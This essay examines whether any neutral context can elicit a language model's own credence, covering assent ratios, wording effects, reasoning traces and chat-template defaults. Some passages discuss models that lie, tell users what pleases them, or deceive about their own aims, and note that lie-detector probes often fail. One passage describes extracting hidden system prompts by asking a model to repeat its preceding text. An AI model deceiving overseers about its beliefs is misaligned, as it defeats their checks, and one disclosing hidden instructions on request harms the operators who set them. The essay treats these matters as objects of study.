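# Whether any neutral context yields a language model's own credence

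## What a model's credence is and what a neutral context would have to do

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every item in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that the item comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and their users often want to know how likely a claim is to be true. Researchers often want to know how confident the model is in its answer. Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a credence, and write it as a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Whether language models have credences is disputed. Credences would also be hard to measure in practice, because the measured number changes with the text around the question.

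Suppose a researcher asks a model how confident it is that Lake Baikal holds more water than the five Great Lakes of North America combined. She first asks in one plain sentence with nothing before it, and gets 0.73. She then adds a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's first message, in which she tells the model to act as a fact-checker who distrusts popular trivia. The number falls to 0.40. When she instead asks at the end of a long, friendly conversation with a user who loves the lake and is planning a trip to Siberia, she gets 0.85. The model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, are the same in all three cases. Which of the three answers, if any, is the model's own credence?

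"Adds nothing" can mean several things, and the plain question fits some of these meanings better than others. The case for answering 0.73 because the plain question adds nothing therefore depends on which meaning is intended.

### From next tokens to degrees of belief

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. What a model computes is

P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁),

the probability of token number n given all the tokens before it. Everything to the right of the bar is the context: all the text the model has read before it produces the output, together with any special tokens that the software inserts to mark who is speaking. To write a reply, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

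The formula assigns probabilities to tokens, not propositions. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are language models rational?* that how likely a token is to appear in a text is different from how strongly anyone believes something. After the words "Flat-earthers hold that the Earth is", a good model gives "flat" a high probability, but that probability isn't confidence that the Earth is flat. To learn anything about the model's credence in the claim about Lake Baikal, the researcher needs a context in which the next tokens bear on that claim. In practice, she has to write a question, which she can word in many ways.

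*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) sorts the usual techniques for measuring a model's credence into three groups. A researcher can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, ask the same question a hundred times and count how often each answer appears, or follow a claim with "True or False?" and read off the probability of the token "True". All three techniques start from a prompt that someone chose.

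Keeling and Street also distinguish two views of what a credence is. On the mentalist view, it is a real internal state that helps to cause behaviour, so a good context might reveal it. On the behaviourist view, common in economics, it is a construct that an observer derives from an agent's pattern of choices, so no single answer could be the credence, however well the observer chose the question. Keeling and Street think researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean the mentalist kind, and that the evidence that models have such credences is so far inconclusive.

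It also matters whether the model is a base model or a post-trained one. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) explain that developers first train a network to predict the next token across trillions of words of text and code. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Further training on example conversations and on responses that people have ranked produces a post-trained model, which answers as a helpful assistant. A bare question is ambiguous for a base model, because a likely continuation might be another question, as in a quiz, or a mistaken reply from someone on a forum.

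Hofweber and colleagues think post-training changes more than how a model talks. A false belief is defective in a way that a false imagining is not. A base model's internal states serve to predict text, much of it false, so truth is not their standard. On their account, even an accurate representation of the world inside a base model is therefore not a belief. Post-training that rewards truthful answers can give those states the missing standard, though they concede that the link may be loose, since raters reward what they take to be true. If they are right, a base model may have no credence for a better context to reveal.

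### Four tests of privilege

A context might deserve special standing because it contains no evidence about the claim, because it is how the model is usually used, because the model's answer there best predicts its answers and choices elsewhere, or because the model is speaking as itself and not as a character. People tend to call a context "neutral" without distinguishing these reasons.

A neutral context must be allowed to contain information, since researchers often want a credence in light of a patient's record or a news report. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) separates a complete context into some evidence and a presentation rule that turns the evidence into text. We can then require that the rule add nothing to the evidence. For the claim about Lake Baikal, the researcher supplies no evidence, so the context comes entirely from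 the rule.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) give a reason to doubt that any rule meets this demand. A model can base its response on anything the input includes or leaves out, so even clever prompting can't reveal what the model "really thinks" independently of the prompt. They add that this is an old problem in the study of people. Psychologists found that subjects choose differently when an experimenter describes the same options in different words, and many interpreted this framing effect as irrational. Levinstein and Herrmann cite Gilboa and colleagues (2020), who suggested that the subjects may instead have treated the wording, and what the experimenter chose not to mention, as evidence.

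The same could be true of the three numbers for Lake Baikal. Suppose the model handled its context as an ideal reasoner would, by Bayes' rule. Then for a claim p and a context c,

odds(p given c) = odds(p) × P(c given p) / P(c given not-p).

The context is neutral about p when the final ratio equals 1. If the plain question is neutral, a credence of 0.73 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour. The fact-checker's instructions lower the odds to 0.67 to 1, as they would for a reader who thought such instructions four times as likely to accompany a false claim as a true one. The friendly conversation roughly doubles the odds. Read this way, the three numbers are consistent, because they come from the same body of opinion updated on different evidence.

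But the arithmetic works equally well from any of the three starting points, so it doesn't show that the plain question has a ratio of 1. People rarely ask whether one lake holds more than five others combined unless the answer is a surprising yes. To find out whether the model allows for this, the researcher would need to know what it expects of people who ask such questions, which is another credence she would have to elicit in some context. Nor do the numbers show that the model is weighing evidence. It may be imitating a sceptic in one case and agreeing to please the user in the other.

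Usual use is easier to establish but proves less. If most people reach a model through a product with its own system prompt, and ask most of their questions in the middle of a conversation, then the bare question is the unusual case. *Pander Score* (2026), a method for measuring how far models defer to their users, relies on varied, realistic prompts in which a user brings up a subject naturally. The prompts never present the proposition for the model to judge, so the researchers infer its credence from its advice, tone and caution. A credence obtained this way is a good guide to what users will encounter, but it depends on who the users are. If a company sold the model only as a fact-checker, 0.40 would be the credence in normal use, even though the system prompt would be as loaded as before.

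The predictive test has the most experimental work behind it, and it too has a history in the study of people. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews from economics and psychology on why reported beliefs are hard to validate. Nobody can observe a belief directly, and asking about it may shape it, so researchers often judge a method by how well the reports predict what people do. With models, Yamin and colleagues could at least prevent the question from affecting the decision, by asking for the probability of a diagnosis in one context and for a decision about the same patient in another. If the reported probability captured all the information the model had, the decision should carry no further information about whether the patient was ill. It did carry some, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

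Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave each of nine models sixteen prompts on up to 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social-science experiments. One prompt asked for a numerical probability. The others asked for ratings, decisions and bets that depended on the same unknown. For the best models, the numerical probability alone had over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. For weak models, the share was much lower. So an identically worded request nearly passes the predictive test in one model and falls well short in another, and checking only whether the wording is loaded would not reveal this difference.

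The remaining test is who is speaking. Post-trained models normally speak as an assistant persona unless the context asks for another character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) notes that these other characters can take very different claims to be true, as a conspiracy theorist would. On this test, the fact-checker's 0.40 looks like the opinion of a character the model was told to play. The friendly conversation assigns no character, so its 0.85 might pass, even though it fails the test on evidence.

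For now, the speaker test rests mostly on argument, because no instrument reliably detects when a model is speaking for itself. Researchers have tried training small classifiers, called probes, to distinguish truthful from dishonest output using the network's internal activity. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight of them on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, and many failed, particularly when correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four kinds of lie detector, two of them probes, and concluded that current ones cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

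### A convention or a finding

A canonical elicitation is a fixed procedure for questioning a model, whose result is to count as the model's credence. It could let researchers compare two models, or one model before and after further training. For that, it would need only to be stable and easy to repeat. The claim that it also reveals what the model believes is much stronger. Chemists similarly report gas volumes at a standard temperature and pressure, because volume depends on both, without claiming that the result is the gas's own volume.

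Keeling and Street's discussion of temperature shows what a reason for the stronger claim might look like. Temperature here is a setting, T, that the user chooses. The network gives each token a score x, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by the rule

pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T).

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token and a high one spreads it out, so a researcher who counts answers over a hundred trials can make the model look more or less confident by changing the temperature. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is not arbitrary, because the weights were learned at that setting. They find no comparable reason to prefer one wording of the question, and training did not fix one. "Did this happen?" and "Is it true that this happened?" can produce different probabilities, and tying the credence to either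 wording would be arbitrary.

Predictive success supplies only part of the missing reason, because Smolin and Wilder's result depends on a convention. Their statistical model infers one hidden number, the credence, from all the answers, and they set the scale of that number so that the plain numerical report equals it on average. Their 90 per cent figure measures order, for instance which patients the language model treats as more likely to be ill, so a language model whose reports all ran somewhat high could score just as well.

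They have some evidence about the level. They described the same decision as a probability threshold, as costs for two kinds of error, and as a bet, with equivalent payoffs. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they plotted, switched its choice closest to the point set by the instructions. Weaker models switched at different points depending on the description, and often required a higher probability before placing a bet. That is a reason to take the strong model's number roughly at face value across those prompts, which vary the stakes and the form of the answer. It doesn't establish whether the number would also predict the answers of a sceptical fact-checker.

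The main positions differ over how much of this a default can deliver:

- The answer to a plain question is the credence. Hofweber and colleagues define it, roughly, by how probable assent is relative to dissent when one asks whether the claim is the case.
- A fresh conversation, with no earlier turns and no added system prompt, is the baseline against which to measure the effect of every other context.
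- The trained assistant's answer is the model's own, and answers in other voices are performances.
- Every prompt induces a perspective, the plain question included, so a model has credences only relative to a context.
- The credence is a latent belief, a single number that an observer infers from many outputs and uses to predict others, as Smolin and Wilder propose. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) is close to this in spirit: since a single prompt may constrain the model's behaviour, it looks for answers that stay consistent across contexts.
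- There may be no fact to find. Smith and Chughtai (2025), writing about how to test models for deception, argue that claims about a model's internal beliefs are difficult to establish at best and, for current models, possibly underdetermined.

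## Asking a plain yes-or-no question

One way to learn whether a person believes something is to ask, and Hofweber and colleagues apply this idea to language models. Under their definition of credence, the Minimal Assent Connection, the model receives only the question "Is it the case that p?", where p is the claim of interest. The model's token probabilities then determine how strongly it leans towards agreeing.

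### From "yes" to a ratio

The simplest version equates the credence with the probability that the next token is "yes":

cr(p) = P(yes | Is it the case that p?)

Hofweber and colleagues expect the probability of "yes" to rise with the model's confidence, but they think it is too low to be the credence itself. A model can also agree by answering "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more", and the probability of "yes" does not include the probability of those replies.

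A researcher could get round this by telling the model to answer only yes or no, or by discarding every other token and rescaling the two that remain. Hofweber and colleagues would rather leave the model and the input alone. An added instruction changes the text that the model is continuing, and a restriction on the output slightly changes the model. The method would then apply only to models that someone had adapted for it, and they want a definition that covers any model and any proposition. So they add up the probabilities of all the replies that agree:

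as(p) = Σ P(s | Is it the case that p?), for every assenting reply s.

The probability of a reply with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the question and the tokens before it. The list of replies to sum can't include both "yes" and "yes, it does", because the probability of "yes" already includes the probability of "yes, it does".

This total is still too low, because a model may avoid the question, for instance by replying that an AI cannot address such matters. Hofweber and colleagues therefore add up the dissenting replies in the same way, call that total ds(p), and ignore everything else:

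cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose the researcher asks whether Lake Baikal holds more water than the five Great Lakes combined. Replies that agree have a total probability of 0.45, including 0.42 for a plain "yes". Replies that disagree have 0.17, including 0.15 for "no". The remaining 0.38 goes to replies that do neither, such as a remark on how hard lake volumes are to measure. The credence is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.17), or about 0.73. The first formula would have given 0.42, wrongly suggesting that the model leans against the claim.

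Nobody can list every way of agreeing, so Hofweber and colleagues also offer the Yes-No approximation, which counts only "yes" and "no". Here it gives 0.42/0.57, or 0.74. How accurate the approximation is in general has to be tested and may vary by model. It gives the same number as discarding all other tokens and rescaling, so Hofweber and colleagues' objection to forcing an answer matters in practice mainly for instructions added to the prompt.

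They also leave out replies in which the model comments on its own certainty, such as "I am quite sure that p" or "it is doubtful". They want to be able to check whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credence, and the check would be partly circular if those expressions helped to determine the credence.

### Agreeing with a claim and with its negation

The researcher then asks whether it is true that Lake Baikal does *not* hold more water than the Great Lakes. Replies that agree get 0.40 and replies that disagree get 0.25, so the credence in the negation is 0.62. But exactly one of the two claims is true, so someone who paid 73 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the first is true, and 62 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the second is true, would spend $1.35 to get back $1.

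Hofweber and colleagues don't see this as a problem for their definition. They never require that as(not-p) equal ds(p), and in the example the two are 0.40 and 0.17. On their view, a rational believer should agree with the negation of a claim about as strongly as it disagrees with the claim, but a believer that doesn't can still have credences. A researcher could make the two answers consistent by averaging 0.73 with 1 − 0.62, which gives 0.555. But every model would then count as coherent in this respect, so the researcher couldn't find out whether any model is incoherent.

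Hofweber and colleagues borrow an argument from the philosopher James Joyce for why a model's credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1. Each credence's score is its squared distance from the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The scores are added, and a lower total is better. If Lake Baikal holds more, the pair 0.73 and 0.62 scores 0.27² + 0.62², about 0.46. If it doesn't, the pair scores about 0.68. The coherent pair 0.555 and 0.445 scores 0.40 in the first case and 0.62 in the second, so it is more accurate either way. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every case. The argument assumes that the believer aims at truth, so Hofweber and colleagues apply it to models post-trained for truthfulness and not to base models, which learn to match text that often contradicts itself.

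*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested whether a current model gives consistent probabilities to a statement and its negation. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, whose weights are public, was given 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of them correct. For each label the researchers asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", and computed the Yes-No approximation. The two probabilities should sum to 1, but their sum differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. In 196 of the 480 pairs, the model rated "no" likelier than "yes" on both questions. For the label "entailment", which means that one sentence follows from another, it gave the statement an average probability of 0.11 and its negation 0.42.

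When Li and colleagues asked the same model to write out its probabilities for "yes" and "no" as numbers, the average miss fell to 0.122 and changed direction. The model leaned towards "yes" on both questions in 47 pairs and towards "no" on both in 10. The researchers conclude that the incoherence comes partly from how the probability is read off, not only from the model's underlying judgement. This makes it harder to blame the model's rationality, since the model appears to deny too much under one method and affirm too much under the other.

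Hofweber and colleagues could reply that this wasn't quite their procedure, since Li and colleagues used a system prompt, told the model to answer in one word and switched off its reasoning. Some systems also do better. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, missed by only 0.064 on the same pairs, and Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied the condition almost perfectly. So the definition can at least give coherent results if the model is good enough, but nobody has shown that it does so with the bare question.

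Hofweber and colleagues note that a model may contradict itself because it learned contradictory training text well, rather than because it is irrational. To separate these explanations, they trained a model from scratch on partly synthetic text whose consistency they controlled. The model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was. Researchers can't run this test on a commercial model because nobody has measured the consistency of its training text.

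### One wording, and sometimes very little probability

The definition uses one wording of the question, and Keeling and Street consider any such choice arbitrary. Suppose "Does Lake Baikal hold more water than the Great Lakes combined?" gives 0.60 where "Is it the case that …?" gave 0.73. Hofweber and colleagues might treat this as a lapse in rationality, as they do with negation. But that reply is weaker here because both numbers are for the same proposition, and a credence function can assign it only one. With negation, the numbers were for two different propositions, so each could be the model's credence. Before calling the model irrational over a change of wording, one has to decide which number is its credence, or accept that it has credences in sentences rather than in what they mean.

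*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses the term "extensionality" for the property at stake, that probabilities attach to events and not to the descriptions of them. It tests for this with bets. If a bettor buys a bet on an event at price q₁ and sells a bet on the same event at price q₂, the net payoff is

(1 − q₁) − (1 − q₂) = q₂ − q₁ if the event happens, and

(0 − q₁) − (0 − q₂) = q₂ − q₁ if it doesn't.

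If the two probabilities are 0.73 and 0.60, the bettor is certain to lose 0.13. When Li and colleagues described the same event once as "not X" and once as "either Y or Z", Qwen3.8-27B's yes-or-no probabilities differed by 0.106 on average. Those descriptions differ in logical form as well as wording, so a change in wording alone might produce a smaller gap.

A researcher could answer this objection by averaging over many wordings. Keeling and Street consider a version of this reply and ask why the average should be closer to the model's credence than the individual answers are.

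The formula also has nothing before the question. A post-trained model normally reads the question inside a chat template, the fixed format that marks who is speaking, so even this simple proposal requires deciding what else to include. There is still a good reason to keep the context short when measuring a model's probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for probabilities of events in stock-market data and calculated the largest profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the answers. Adding irrelevant details to the context could multiply that profit tenfold. A short question avoids this source of error, but that doesn't show that the answer is what the model believes.

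A separate difficulty is that the ratio does not depend on the total probability of the agreeing and disagreeing replies. If agreeing replies get 0.03 and disagreeing replies 0.01, the credence is 0.75, although the model would almost always give some other reply. The ratio can even be above 0.5 when the model's usual answer is that the claim is probably false. Suppose a model answers "Probably not" with probability 0.90, "Yes" with 0.06 and "No" with 0.04. Hofweber and colleagues exclude "Probably not" because it comments on the model's certainty, so the credence is 0.60.

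This could happen with questions that models tend to decline. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models, a common kind of post-trained model, with their written answers to multiple-choice questions. The two matched poorly, and the probabilities were least reliable on sensitive topics, where refusals are likely. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more robust than first-token probabilities when researchers altered the questions. The models in both studies are now old. The studies are also stronger evidence against the shortcut than against the full definition, which includes longer replies.

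A sensible precaution is to report the total, as(p) + ds(p), with the ratio, and to withhold a credence when the total is small. In Li and colleagues' experiment the median total was 0.968, but for the "either Y or Z" questions it was below 0.8 almost 30 per cent of the time. They had instructed the model to say yes or no, so totals for the bare question may well be lower. The precaution also did little to reduce the average miss on negation pairs, which fell only from 0.293 to 0.292 when they kept just the answers with a total of at least 0.8.

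### Revealed belief

Hofweber and colleagues restrict their account to what they call revealed belief, the belief that a model's answers to questions display. If a model can lie, that is, assert what it doesn't believe, its answers may give a credence of 0.9 in a claim it takes to be false. They accept that their definition won't work for such a model. Making sense of a lie requires some idea of what the model believes apart from the text it produces, and they aren't sure that anyone can have that.

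The restriction is honest, but it means the researcher has to assume that the model isn't lying before she relies on the 0.73, and the definition gives her no way to check. An answer meant to please the user would cause the same problem. The best reply is that researchers face this with people too, and usually treat an answer as sincere until something else in the person's behaviour conflicts with it. A model has little reason to deceive when asked a plain question about the volume of a lake. It may have more reason when asked about its own aims or its willingness to follow rules, so assuming sincerity there requires other evidence.

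### Best guesses and reasoning

Even a sincere model might answer "yes" with a probability very different from its confidence. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, explain why with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Someone who wants to predict the tosses correctly as often as possible should say "heads" 100 per cent of the time, even though her credence in heads is 0.6.

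Post-training often rewards a model for being right, which favours putting all the probability on the best guess. A model that was 73 per cent sure about Lake Baikal would do best by answering "yes" every time, and the Minimal Assent Connection would then give it a credence of 1. In practice developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities, which keeps the probability of "yes" below 1. A measured probability of 0.73 could therefore be a confidence of 0.6 that training has exaggerated. Researchers often find that answer probabilities exceed the rate of correct answers, and call this overconfidence. Wagner and Abend think it is a category error to expect the two to match.

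Hofweber and colleagues could reply that if a model is more likely to say "yes" to claims it is surer of, the ratio still ranks its beliefs by strength. A ranking would be enough for many purposes, such as picking out the answers that most need checking. It wouldn't be enough for theirs, because Joyce's argument and the sum-to-1 test both require the ratio's value to measure how confident the model is.

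Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model for the probability. A model that aims to be accurate then does best by reporting its real estimate, because that estimate is the answer to the question. They don't claim that current models do this well. In Li and colleagues' test, the probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B wrote out were more coherent than its yes-or-no probabilities but very coarse. Across 960 questions it used only eight different values, and 70 per cent of its answers were 0.95 or 0.05.

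The problem gets worse with reasoning models, which write out their working, called a thinking trace, before they answer. The first token after the question is then the start of the working. The probability of "yes" there reflects how the model tends to begin, which may have nothing to do with the question about lakes. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) gives an example from school maths problems. Gemma4-31B-it, a post-trained model, gave its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely about 0.0000003. When the researchers forced it to begin with each of the less likely tokens, it solved nearly as many problems. The opening mattered more in the base version, where the share of correct solutions fell from 70 per cent with the most likely token to 55 per cent with the twentieth.

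Researchers have a few ways round this. They can switch the reasoning off, as Li and colleagues did, but then they are measuring the model in a mode that its users may rarely see. They can skip ahead to the answer. *The First Token Knows* (2026) takes its confidence score from the first token that carries content, passing over spaces, punctuation and labels such as "Answer:". This works when the preamble is empty. After a thinking trace, the answer's probability depends on what the trace contains. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives the usual formula for an answer a with tokens a₁ to a_L, after a question x and reasoning r:

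confidence = P(a₁ | x, r) × P(a₂ | x, r, a₁) × … × P(a_L | x, r, a₁, …, a_L₋₁).

If the reasoning ends with "so Lake Baikal holds slightly more", "yes" is almost certain to follow. The formula measures how firmly the answer follows from the reasoning, which may itself be doubtful.

The full definition allows a more faithful repair, since Hofweber and colleagues already permit assenting replies of many tokens. A thinking trace z followed by "yes" can count as one long assenting reply, which gives

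as(p) = Σ P(z | question) × P(yes | question, z), over every possible trace z.

A researcher cannot add up every possible trace, but can estimate the sum by running the model many times and counting how often it agrees with the claim. This method follows the definition, but it has the same problem with best guesses. The model might estimate in every run that the claim is about 70 per cent likely, and answer "yes" each time because that is the better guess. Its measured credence would then be 1, even though every trace contained the figure 0.7.

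*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the confidence a model should have before it reasons, when it can judge only how likely it is to get such a question right, from the confidence it should have afterwards in the particular answer it reached. The two can differ and both be correct, because the model has more information after reasoning. The formula for the Minimal Assent Connection conditions only on the question, so it fits the confidence before reasoning. But users get their answer after the model has added hundreds or thousands of tokens to its own context, which would not be neutral even if the question were.

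### Whether the attributions could all be wrong

Keeling and Street doubt more generally that the three usual techniques measure a model's inner degree of confidence. A technique can do this only if something carries information about that confidence into the result, and they find no secure link of this kind in any of the three.

When a model states its confidence as a number, the software has picked that number at random from several the model might have produced. One run might give 90 per cent and the next 75, so whether any single report is right depends partly on chance. Asking many times and looking at the spread would help, as Keeling and Street accept, but this turns the first technique into a version of the second.

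The results of the second technique, counting answers over repeated trials, depend on the method for picking tokens as well as on temperature. Top-p sampling, a common method, picks only from the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. In the Lake Baikal example, "yes" alone has a probability of 0.42, so with a threshold of 0.4 the model would say "yes" in every trial, and the researcher would conclude that it was certain. Keeling and Street think she can avoid this by setting the threshold to 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but they still see no explanation of why the frequency of an answer should match a degree of belief.

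For the third technique, reading off token probabilities, Keeling and Street follow much the same steps as Hofweber and colleagues and arrive at the same ratio, which they call the normalised bridge principle, but they reject it. The ratio includes "yes" but not "triangle" because only "yes" expresses an attitude to the claim. By that standard, "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure" belong in the calculation too. But each of those words expresses a degree of confidence and also has its own probability, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine, say, 0.70 for "yes" and 0.12 for "probably" into one number.

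So attributions of credence could fail in two ways. Models might have no credences, in which case every attribution is false. Or models might have credences that the techniques don't track, in which case attributions would generally be false, with a few correct by luck. Keeling and Street call the second case a distinct possibility but don't claim that it is actual. They also find it plausible that models have credences. Their later paper with two co-authors, *Deflating Deflationism* (Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues, 2025), critically examines arguments meant to debunk the idea of AI mentality.

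Part of the sceptical case depends on taking the numbers too exactly. A researcher who says that the model's credence in a claim is 0.73 is very probably wrong. Her method can be much less precise if she says only that the credence is above 0.5, and a fair amount of random variation or odd wording won't matter. A systematic error, such as the push towards best guesses, can still make this weaker conclusion wrong.

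She can also appeal to prediction. People can reasonably trust an instrument they can't explain if its readings predict other things. Two years after Keeling and Street wrote, Smolin and Wilder found that a strong model's stated probabilities predict most of its other answers and decisions. This is evidence for trusting stated numbers from the best models, but not for trusting the yes-or-no ratio, which they didn't measure.

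Hofweber and colleagues could give a third reply, that a model's credence is its tendency to agree rather than disagree. On that view, there is no further quantity that their ratio could fail to measure. But this reply fits badly with the rest of their project. They set out to study rationality in a sense that concerns a system's internal states, including beliefs, and how those states cause its behaviour. A tendency to say "yes" is behaviour, so to connect it to belief in their sense, they would need evidence that some internal state of confidence produces the ratio and varies with it.

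## What the model still reads when there is no system prompt

A researcher who wants as little context as possible might send a model the question about Lake Baikal with no system prompt. Software still adds text to the question before it reaches the network, so the model's answer is not a response to the question alone. Developers disagree about what that added text should be.

### From the question to the input

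A chat template is a small program that comes with a post-trained model. It takes a list of messages, each with a role such as "user", and joins them into one text with special tokens at the boundaries. Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba with public weights, is a simple example. Write OPEN for the token that begins a turn and CLOSE for the token that ends it, and leave out the line breaks. If the researcher sends only her question to a model from the Qwen2.5 series, the model receives this:

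OPEN system You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant. CLOSE OPEN user Does Lake Baikal hold more water than the five Great Lakes combined? CLOSE OPEN assistant

According to Qwen's guide to running its models, *Hugging Face transformers*, the software supplies the two sentences about Qwen whenever the user doesn't specify a system prompt. The label "assistant" at the end of the prompt makes the model reply to the question instead of adding to it. The label also names a speaker, whose answers may or may not be the model's own.

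The later Qwen3 models have no default system message, as Qwen's *Key Concepts* explains. The same request then produces a shorter input:

OPEN user Does Lake Baikal hold more water than the five Great Lakes combined? CLOSE OPEN assistant

Llama 3.1, from Meta, and gpt-oss, from OpenAI, also have public weights, and their formats add other things.

| Model | What comes before the question when nobody writes a system prompt |
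|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | The model's name and maker, and "You are a helpful assistant." |
| Qwen3 | Only the label for the user's turn |
| Llama 3.1 | A start token, the date when the model's knowledge ends, and today's date |
| gpt-oss, in the recommended format | The model's name and maker, the same two dates, a reasoning level and a list of output channels |

Meta puts a start token before the text even for base models, while Qwen uses none. The context must still contain at least one token, because the network needs input to make a prediction.

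The gpt-oss format, called harmony, uses two messages where most formats use one. The "system" message contains the model's identity, the dates and the reasoning level, and the "developer" message contains what people usually call the system prompt. A researcher can therefore write no system prompt in the usual sense and still send a system message that begins "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." OpenAI's guide includes this line in the most basic system message it recommends, but it also has an example input with only a user's question and the start of the assistant's message. So even for this one model, "no system prompt" could mean either input.

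Harmony also affects how a researcher can read the answer, because the model's output begins by naming a channel, such as one for reasoning or one for the final reply. A yes-or-no ratio computed at the first output token would therefore measure a formatting decision instead of the answer.

### What the added lines can change

Whether a template is neutral in the evidential sense depends on the claim. A date line is irrelevant to the volume of a lake, but it is strong evidence about whether a recent event is over. In *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, a discussion on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, a Llama user complained that the template always gave the date as 26 July 2024, although it was already November. The Paris Olympics ran from 26 July to 11 August that year, so if the researcher had asked in November whether they were over, a model that relied on the date line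 should have answered no. A template that gives the correct date avoids this problem, but its input changes every day.

An identity line could matter in the same way for questions about Alibaba or its competitors. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) used one-sentence identity lines to tell models that another company had made them. Removing the line doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* reports that, even without a default message, Qwen3 correctly names its creator when asked. For a claim about Alibaba, the input without an identity line may therefore be no more neutral than the input with one.

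The text can also include the reasoning setting. In harmony, this is a line such as "Reasoning: high", and the default is medium. Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, always reasons before it answers and defaults to the highest of its three effort levels. If the researcher leaves both models at their defaults, she compares one at medium effort with another at its maximum, and the amount of reasoning can change the confidence she measures.

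She also has to choose a language for the question. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tests language as an experimental condition. The researchers wrote most of their system prompts in English, French, German and Italian, so that the language could match the request or differ from it. She could also ask the question about Lake Baikal in all four languages, but she would then have four answers and need a reason to prefer one.

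### Omitted, empty and hidden prompts

An empty system prompt can have a different effect from no system prompt. The Qwen2.5 template inserts its default, which includes the sentences about Qwen, only if the first message isn't a system message. A researcher can therefore remove those sentences by sending a system message with no text, but not by leaving the message out.

Published experiments use both kinds of baseline. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared 72 system prompts with a baseline that left out the system message, while the study of criminal courts used an empty system prompt. Both choices are reasonable, but with a Qwen2.5 model, leaving out the message would keep Alibaba's default prompt and an empty one would remove it. A reader might take both to mean that the model had no instructions.

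The input can also change while the researcher's code stays the same. yuchenlin, in *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, noticed that a template update had added the two date lines to every query. Another participant complained that the hidden prefix was causing "massive headaches". bigmoyan, in *fix-default-system-prompt*, explained that one of Moonshot AI's templates failed to add the default system prompt when a conversation had no earlier messages, and the company merged a fix. This error affected the fresh conversations that researchers use as a baseline.

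A researcher can print the string and check it if the model's weights are public, but if she can reach the model only through a company's servers, the provider may add text that she never sees. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of leaked system prompts, notes that companies rarely publish them. The leaked prompts consist mainly of operational instructions, with less about values or refusals. For *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, the researchers asked GPT-4o in July 2025 to repeat the words above their message, and its reply began with the same ChatGPT identity line that harmony uses. Gemini 2.5 Flash first repeated their prompt, so they asked for its instructions one line at a time and got what they call an approximation. A model's account of its hidden prompt is itself a model output, so it can't prove what the prompt contains.

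### How far apart the neutral baselines are

The choice of baseline would matter little if all the plausible baselines produced the same answers. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024), Luz de Araujo and Roth tested something close to this on seven now-outdated models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. They gave the models 162 personas, from "engineer" to "Fidel Castro", and questions from five datasets. For comparison, they also ran the models with no persona and with 30 control personas, which were "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it. Since the paraphrases mean roughly the same thing, differences between their results should come from the models' sensitivity to wording.

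Three datasets had questions with right answers, covering common misconceptions, academic subjects and social stereotypes. On these, a model with a control persona was mostly about as accurate as the same model with no persona. Accuracy varied much more across the other personas. On the misconception questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy differed by 38.56 percentage points between its best and worst personas.

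Two prompts can produce similar accuracy but different answers. If each leads to 80 correct answers out of 100, the model could still answer up to 40 of the questions differently, because its 20 mistakes under one prompt could fall on different questions from its 20 under the other. To learn the model's credence about one lake, we need the prompts to agree on that question, and an accuracy score can't show whether they do.

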